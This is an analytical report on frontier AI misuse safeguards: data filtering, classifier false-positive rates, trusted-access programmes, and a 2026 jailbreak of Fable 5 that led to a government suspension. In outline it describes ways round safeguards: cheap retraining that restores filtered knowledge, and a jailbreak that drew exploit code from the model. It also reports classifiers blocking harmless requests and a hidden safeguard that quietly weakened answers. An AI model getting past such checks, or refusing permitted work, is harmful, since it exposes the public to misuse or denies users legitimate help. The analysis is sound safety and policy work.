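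The filtered models did much worse on a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, with no measurable loss in other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected with existing methods. But these were small models, and even the unfiltered version got only about half of the biology questions right, when guessing would get a quarter.

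Filtering training data has a serious weakness when the missing information is available elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models did well on questions about it. The researchers note that an attacker with a search tool could read the paper too, so the model might not add much. That point is less reassuring for an agent that can read and combine hundreds of papers. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the abstract. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

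Anthropic has tried filtering material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this cut the model's margin over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful knowledge, without damaging useful abilities. For example, a model that scored 55% where guessing gives 25% would drop to about 45%. This reduction is useful, but a model that keeps two-thirds of its margin still needs other safeguards.

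More recent work makes filtering look less durable. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested it on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some without any viral proteins in the training data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unaffected, and the difference grew with model size. In predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size as unfiltered ones did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, much of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses, and performance on some other families hardly changed.

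Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, using at most about $80 of computing time for the largest model. The researchers also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Computing power is therefore not much of an obstacle, but data might be. O'Brien and colleagues note that their harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and that dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. An attacker with enough expertise to collect it would also need the model less.

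Going beyond filtering may help. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) periodically trained a model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while it learned from everything else. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, matching an unfiltered model took an attacker over 20 times as much further training as it did with filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but an attacker may still be able to afford the training. If the $80 figure carried over to such a model, it would cost about $1,600.

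Another drawback of filtering is that removing a dual-use subject such as virology from a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model by training the missing material back into the filtered one, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users' models access to a database of the missing information. Either approach would let a provider offer trusted access without relying entirely on a classifier, but it would take more work than loosening a classifier and would be hard to adjust for each customer.

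*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government or company could use all three approaches to suppress information about historical events or political views. Filtering training data is particularly worrying because a model can't bring up something it never learned unless later training or the user supplies it. Users may also not notice a gap in the model's knowledge, whereas they can see from a refusal that something is being withheld.

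The evidence on filtering comes mostly from biology and medicine, where a developer can identify dangerous knowledge by subject. Filtering would probably be harder in cybersecurity, because a model that can find and repair software flaws already has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Most of that knowledge comes from ordinary programming, and removing enough of it to prevent attacks could make the model a worse programmer. A provider that wants to sell a good coding model will therefore probably have to control what the model does with the knowledge.

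## How much legitimate work do the classifiers block?

Dangerous requests are so rare that nearly everyone a classifier interrupts, even a very accurate one, is doing something harmless.

In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are truly dangerous. Its classifier flags 0.05% of all requests and catches 95% of the dangerous ones:

flagged requests = 10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

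dangerous requests among them = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

chance that a flagged request is dangerous = 9.5 / 5,000 ≈ 0.19%, or about one in 500

A classifier can flag very few requests and still be wrong about most of them, because the flag rate is a share of all 10 million requests, while the chance that a flag is right is a share of only the 5,000 flags. A flag is still very informative. A random request has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and a flagged request is almost 2,000 times as likely to be dangerous. But for half its flags to be right, the classifier could flag only 19 requests a day, and could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in a million.

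If each wrong flag takes ten minutes of a user's time, users lose about 88 hours for every dangerous request stopped, which may still be worthwhile because that loss is small compared with a serious attack. Catching the last few dangerous requests can take far more of users' time. If the provider instead flags 5% of requests and catches all ten dangerous ones, it stops one more dangerous request every two days but adds 495,000 flags a day. That is 990,000 more interruptions for each extra dangerous request stopped, or about 80 years of full-time work at ten minutes each.

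That calculation depends heavily on what share of dangerous requests the narrower filter misses. If it caught only half of them, the same change would cause 99,000 interruptions for each extra dangerous request stopped. A provider can count the requests it flags but not the dangerous ones that nobody noticed, so it has to guess what share the filter misses.

### Why Fable 5's safety margin was so wide

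Anthropic assumed that a narrow filter on Fable 5 might miss too much. Its diagram of the cyber classifiers shows requests ranging from harmless through ambiguous to harmful, with a safety margin that extends the blocked area into the harmless part. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifier would have to rate a harmful request as much safer than it is to let it pass.

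Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so it could release the model quickly while limiting misuse, which it thought could be catastrophic in biology. Lawyers and accountants would benefit from the early release and rarely encounter the filters, but biologists and security professionals would encounter them constantly.

This choice was more reasonable than it looks from the number of harmless requests blocked, because the alternative Anthropic describes was to hold the whole model back for longer. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 in June still got answers from what had been Anthropic's best generally available model a week earlier. But the argument gets weaker the longer the temporary filter stays, because biologists fall further behind people in other fields.

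A wide margin also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. Anthropic treats blocks on clearly benign work, such as debugging, as likely false positives. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. By that definition, refusing an authorised penetration tester isn't a false positive, so a classifier can have a low false-positive rate and still block a lot of legitimate requests.

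Fable 5.1 has an even wider cyber margin because it is better at hacking, yet the same system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This could happen if the newer classifier is better at recognising harmless requests, so fewer of them look doubtful enough to fall inside the margin. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### What the published rates count

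The published figures range from a twentieth of one percent to nearly everything, partly because they measure different things.

| System | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probe and text classifier, trial ending in January 2026 | 0.05% | Real traffic that the system would have refused because of weapons content |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback |
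| Fable 5, June 2026 | Almost all | Biology queries that Anthropic sent to a weaker model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 4.7% | Benign requests in SecureBio's biology test that the system didn't allow |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 2.2% | Harmless requests in OpenAI's biology tests that Astra wrongly refused |

The first two figures seem to differ a hundredfold, but a session can contain many exchanges, and one flag is enough to count the whole session. If each exchange has the same independent chance r of a flag, and a session has 20 exchanges, then:

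share of sessions with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − r)²⁰

If the classifiers flagged 0.05% of exchanges, as they did in January, about 1% of sessions would contain a flag. For 5% of sessions to contain one, they would have to flag about 0.26% of exchanges, which is roughly five times the January rate rather than a hundred times. Flags probably cluster, because someone who asks one question about a virus often asks several more. If they do, more than 0.26% of exchanges would fall back. Fable 5's broader filters could account for the rest of the difference.

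The session figure also doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. The day after launch, *The Register* asked Anthropic to quantify Fable 5's refusals and got no immediate answer (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). The base rates suggest that nearly all the affected users were harmless, though many of their requests probably fell within subjects that Anthropic meant to block.

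At launch, Anthropic's description was "most requests related to biology and chemistry". In August, it used the slightly stronger "almost all". Neither description includes a percentage.

The figures for OpenAI's Astra come from tests, not from live use. The 4.7% is close to Fable's "under 5%" only by coincidence, because SecureBio's test consists of biology requests, whereas most Fable sessions have nothing to do with biology. If Astra wrongly blocked 4.7% of all users' biology requests and biology made up 2% of its traffic, those blocks would affect about 0.09% of all requests.

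Anthropic's later figures are percentage reductions, which are hard to interpret without a starting rate. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. The two measures differ because part of the reduction came from allowing people to look for software vulnerabilities. A rule change like this can remove blocks that were correct under the old rules, without making the classifier more accurate.

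Combining the 60% reduction with the further 55% that Pogorelec reported for Fable 5.2 would suggest that safeguards intervene only 18% as often on Fable 5.2 as they did on Fable 5 (0.40 × 0.45). This estimate is rough because the 60% is an average per Claude Code session for one group of safeguards, while the 55% is a reduction in the number of blocked requests in a different test. Interventions have clearly become less frequent, at least since the summer. At the end of June, Anthropic had briefly increased them with a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

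Outsiders can measure block rates, but their results go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test that gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from different academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 for comparison. It warns that its rates reflect only the time of testing, because the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without any change to the model.

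### The August change to the biology filters

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution for its biology classifier, mainly to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes before retraining the classifier.

Anthropic found that the update cut biology fallbacks across its products by 85%. It expected the change to unblock everyday health and classroom questions and to help doctors and nurses with clinical tasks.

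Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that researchers gained much less from the update because it still barred dual-use work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised researchers a separate access programme.

An 85% reduction in biology fallbacks can therefore leave some users with as many as before. If professional researchers had accounted for 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks, and the update removed 850 but none of theirs, their share of the fallbacks would rise from 10% to 67%.

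A month later, Anthropic described the result more narrowly, writing that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, and that questions about life sciences research and development would still go to Opus. This is more useful to a working biologist than the August figure for all biology fallbacks, because it makes clear whose requests the change was for.

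### Complaints from users

Many of the June complaints were about requests with no plausible connection to a weapon or an attack. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session on his account. Claburn reports that Famulare had typed only "hello!" in one of these sessions. Famulare also said the switch was silent, although Anthropic had promised to notify users.

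Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology filter. Other users filed reports with Anthropic about a blocked attempt to edit an application security architect's résumé, and about software for managing a laboratory that had nothing to do with research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch, but was getting a normal answer by the time the article came out.

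These examples can't show how common the problem was, because people rarely post when a model answers normally. But some of the errors didn't involve difficult judgements about dual use, since the blocked requests included a greeting and a question about protein that an encyclopedia could answer.

In a case like Famulare's, the classifier may have reacted to text the user hadn't typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for later models, says the company's classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memory, files and search results. Famulare said no files or tool results were present, so they can't have been the cause. Saved memory might have been, but that is a guess.

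Anthropic mostly agreed with the complaints about excessive blocking. Before the release, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told *Fortune* that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first and was working to improve this. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). After the launch, a spokesperson told *The Register* that the safeguards had been too strict and that Anthropic was trying to reduce false positives in biological research. Anthropic also asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow the filters.

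Much of the anger in June was about a different safeguard, hidden when Fable 5 launched, that weakened the model's answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* distinguishes the measures Anthropic told users about from those that changed the model without users' knowledge. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the loss of access "in an under the table fashion" appalling. Anthropic apologised within about a day and made the safeguard visible.

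In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. If this is right, Anthropic blocks some harmless biology and cybersecurity requests because it tells users when a filter has acted. That tradeoff seems worthwhile, because a biologist who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, but one who gets a weakened answer without being told may rely on it.

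### What an average hides

A low average rate can include a few people whom the classifier blocks for most of the day. In another invented example, 100,000 people each send 20 requests a day, and 50 of them are virologists. The classifier flags 16 of each virologist's 20 requests but only one in 10,000 of everyone else's:

virologists: 50 × 16 = 800 flags

everyone else: 99,950 × 20 × 0.0001 ≈ 200 flags

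overall flag rate = 1,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.05%

The average flag rate of 0.05% matches the rate in Anthropic's January trial. A typical user would see a flag about once every 500 days, while each virologist would lose 80% of a day's requests. Virologists make up one user in 2,000 but would receive four-fifths of the flags. If a provider reported only the average, the figure would be accurate, but virologists would learn almost nothing from it about how often their own requests are flagged.

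Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguard on AI development is a real example of the same effect. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their traffic (0.03 / 0.1). They probably sent more than average, so the share would be smaller, but still far above 0.03%.

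Benchmarks also show that Fable 5's filters affected some subjects much more than others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, the safeguards reduced the model's accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Even the much older Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% without an attack in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, so a drop this large probably means that blocked questions counted as wrong. In the chat product, Opus 4.8 would have answered those questions instead, so users would have lost less. But the result suggests that the filters blocked a large share of advanced science questions, even though more than 95% of sessions at the time had no fallback.

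The loss is smaller when a weaker model takes over. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. On tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These three figures imply that the safeguards intervened in about 15% of tasks:

(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 0.15

This is at least three times the share of ordinary sessions with a fallback. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap in pass rates isn't an exact measure of how much the fallback lowered the pass rate.

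Agents probably encounter the filters more often because their tasks are long and they read so much. In the earlier calculation, a 0.26% chance of a flag per exchange affected 5% of sessions with 20 exchanges. The same rate would affect about 40% of sessions with 200 exchanges. An agent that investigates a break-in may have to read malicious code and server logs, and a classifier that checks everything the agent reads could flag any of it, even if the defender asked for nothing suspicious.

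Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 allow a more direct comparison, since they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. Opus models took over the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so the gap remained even with a fallback. Some of the gap could be chance variation. If the rest comes from the safeguards, they prevented Fable from completing up to about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could complete, and a programmer who never works on security might not notice any difference.

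## Who can use the models with fewer filters?

Trusted-access programmes rely on evidence from outside the conversation, such as a university post and an institution that will take responsibility for the work. A virologist whose work a classifier keeps blocking can offer this evidence. Rewording the question won't help, because an attacker could use the same words. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the application form for one of these programmes, says the extra information helps the company distinguish well-run life-science users from people with no legitimate scientific need.

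Even imperfect vetting can improve the odds a lot. In the earlier invented example, about one flagged request in 500 was dangerous. Suppose each of those requests comes from a different person, everyone applies for access, and vetting accepts 80% of the legitimate applicants and 1% of the attackers:

legitimate applicants accepted = 499 × 0.80 ≈ 399

attackers accepted = 1 × 0.01 = 0.01

attackers among those accepted ≈ 0.01 / 399, or about one in 40,000

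The real odds would be worse if attackers were more eager than other people to apply, which is plausible. But vetting also discourages misuse, because a provider can easily trace someone who has given it their passport and their employer's name.

### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving a small group of large organisations access to Mythos Preview. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon and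 wanted to give defenders a head start.

In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

Smaller organisations and individuals can apply to a different programme, which at first loosened the cyber filters only on Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced this arrangement on 6 October, all of which include Mythos.

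| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration-testing firms and in-house attack teams | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
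| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Authorised high-risk testing of critical infrastructure | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants a track record, which a testing firm can show with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply recent evidence of its work. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

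Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into the Specialized tier. It reviews new applicants for that tier together with the US government.

Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The biology filters also stay on. Classifiers may still block work that an approved user's tier allows, because Anthropic hasn't finished adjusting the filters.

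Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data and let people review automated safety flags. Some customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep it. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use the model for clients has to apply again. So far, Anthropic doesn't approve products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

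Google takes part in these programmes as a Glasswing partner and as a cloud provider through which approved customers can use Claude.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic has opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, the access programme it promised biologists in August. It gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can also apply for access to the November model.

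OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research accepts only organisations. The applicant must prove their identity and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. Once an organisation is approved, OpenAI's main models will give it some riskier dual-use answers, but OpenAI still monitors the conversations and blocks the most dangerous help.

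The terms make the organisation responsible for much of the supervision. It must have controls against misuse by its own staff and name someone to oversee access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It must also cover third parties' claims arising from use that breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI can end access without a refund. A university therefore has financial reasons to monitor its researchers, and OpenAI can hold the university responsible as well as the individual user.

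OpenAI also has a specialised life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, with its own access process. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers sponsored access to trusted developers building defences against biological threats.

### What Daybreak unlocks

OpenAI's programme for security professionals is Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak access. In August, OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders need advanced models before attackers start using AI at scale.

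The Blue tier covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Red adds advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. Individual adults can apply for Blue but must turn on OpenAI's stronger account security. Red is for organisations, with a few exceptions. Organisations in either tier may not pass their access on to customers.

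For Astra's launch in September, OpenAI measured how many tasks its models completed with the standard safeguards and with Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

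The standard safeguards withhold nearly everything in the table that Blue makes available. The share withheld is about 97% for Astra's proof-of-concept exploits ((92 − 2.4) / 92) and about 90% for red-teaming. These figures cover the whole system, so they don't separate what the classifiers withhold from what the model itself refuses. They also come from a test of whether the safeguards obstruct useful defensive work, so an attacker who disguised a request might get more than 2.4%.

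Blue still withholds a lot. On a separate test of a much wider range of advanced cyber requests, Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5%. Some of the failures could reflect a lack of ability, but Astra can break into a well-protected browser, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason. OpenAI regards the low score as consistent with its aim of blocking work outside Blue's scope.

The 92% figure doesn't apply to every Blue user today. At the end of November, OpenAI loosened Astra's safeguards for Blue users only if they worked in a workspace or API organisation that it had also approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself. Blue alone still reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models. An independent researcher can therefore get fewer refusals, but usually not on OpenAI's best model.

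### Stolen and misused accounts

Trusted accounts are useful to defenders, and the same access makes them valuable to thieves. In OpenAI's test, Blue increased the share of proof-of-concept exploits that Astra completed by a factor of about 38. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted accounts and approved users who exceed their permission. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that a group of outsiders on Discord reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a restricted model, partly through a contractor's access.

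A large programme should expect some thefts even if each account is well protected. Suppose 200 organisations each have 25 users, and each account has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year:

chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

For a single organisation with 25 users, the chance would be about 2.5%. Limiting the number of users therefore helps, but a provider also has to limit what a thief can do before anyone notices.

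Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks. From 15 December, Defense users will also need phishing-resistant logins and will have to stop using API keys, which work for anyone who copies them. Monitoring and the remaining blocks should reduce the damage from stolen credentials. They are less useful against an employee of a penetration-testing firm who attacks a system without permission, because most of that person's activity would look like their normal work.

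A provider can also give people a model's results without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without letting the customer prompt Mythos. This removes many opportunities for misuse, though a list of unpatched flaws would still help someone who had submitted another company's code.

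### People without the right institution

Vetting favours people who already have credentials. In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user who identifies as a virologist in Taiwan reports getting refusals on a personal account and says their university has no institutional account through which to set up trusted access. The complaint is unverified, but it is consistent with OpenAI's rules, which give individuals no route into its biology programme. Taiwan is rich and has a strong research sector, so a scientist at a poorly funded university elsewhere might have more trouble.

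A skilled cybersecurity tester may not be able to afford professional certificates or may work somewhere the providers don't trust. Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing an organisation include the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. OpenAI is restricting access in high-risk jurisdictions. The government of such a country could demand the account of even an honest hospital security team.

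Anthropic and OpenAI have partial answers to this objection. Both let individuals apply for their basic cyber tier, and Anthropic's rules for small testing firms don't require a well-known accreditation. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Anthropic promised more places in the US and overseas in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out to a starting price of $8 for Mythos 5.2.

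People who can't get access may still benefit from the work of those who can. If a vetted team fixes a flaw in a widely used open-source program, anyone who installs the update gets the protection, including the hospital in the untrusted country. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for such work. The argument is much weaker in biology, because a virologist with a failing experiment needs an answer to a particular question, and a discovery in another laboratory may not provide it.

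### Who decides who is a defender?

When a private company gives only some security firms access to a much better model, it also affects which firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, had it from the start. A smaller competitor with equally good engineers could have fallen behind because it lacked access.

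The providers also have a financial interest. Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales for cyber defence a critical source of revenue. OpenAI first gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government, and declined to name the organisations. OpenAI says that a purchase can't guarantee access to Daybreak, which rules out the most obvious form of favouritism. But one of its criteria is how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which probably favours large vendors.

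Anthropic's October rules made its choices more predictable. Applicants can see what evidence each tier requires, and can apply again seven days after a refusal. Anthropic keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some discretion is unavoidable, because someone has to be able to cut off a suspicious account quickly. Complaints about Anthropic's discretion are stronger when they concern slower decisions, such as which countries or kinds of customer to exclude, because someone outside the company would have time to hear an appeal.

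Government involvement makes Anthropic less of a sole judge of who gets access, but it means that a foreign defender, such as a European utility that depends on the model, has to consider decisions in Washington as well as Anthropic's. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large security projects like it. For now, Anthropic decides who gets the lower tiers and works with the US government on the highest.

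## What happens when someone gets past a classifier?

The provider has to learn of the bypass, judge how serious it is, and fix it before an attacker uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic had to do this three days after releasing Fable 5. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the public lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

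Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got Fable to provide information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have withheld. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Several outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns himself, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026, in *Fortune*). At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning.

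Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take it down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

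Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, *Fortune*). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). His wording suggests that the government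 thought the risk had fallen.

### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, which Fable's classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

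Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that the researchers had obtained the kind of help the model was supposed to give defenders.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that neither the government nor the "trusted partner" that had found the jailbreak shared Anthropic's view that it wasn't serious. According to New Kerala (2026), he also found Anthropic's position hard to reconcile with its earlier warnings about how dangerous Mythos was. Tom's Hardware reports that he claimed the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. If he is right, the flaws in Amazon's report may have been only some of what an attacker could get.

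Anthropic's tests show that other models could produce what Amazon's researchers obtained, but they don't show that the technique would have failed on harder tasks. To find out, someone would have to try it on work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but the results in its announcement cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

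The government has published even less. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When lawmakers asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the public can't see what CAISI found or when.

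Nolan also describes a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. The UK AI Security Institute's separate jailbreak, which sometimes got Fable through several steps of a malicious task, looks more worrying than anything published about Amazon's jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted at the time that it was unclear whether the institute's work had contributed to the order.

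On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about the particular findings, but the government's complaint about how the company responded is harder to dismiss. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a senior official's view that the company didn't take the request seriously enough. It also includes a denial from a source close to Anthropic, who says the company received no details and never refused to fix anything.

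Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic clearly didn't want to withdraw a model over a finding it considered minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases. That seems right if any narrow jailbreak is enough to require withdrawal, since Anthropic expects every model to have some. But officials also had reason not to rely on Anthropic's own first assessment, because Anthropic would lose money by agreeing with them.

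Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Some members of Congress had similar concerns. A letter of 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), describes the order as a significant new use of export controls that raises questions for the wider AI industry. At the July hearing, Kessler confirmed that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and said that they didn't need to. Abroad, the suspension strengthened calls for countries to control their own AI. A British MP said that UK hospitals had been using Fable when it became unavailable.

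### The repair and its price

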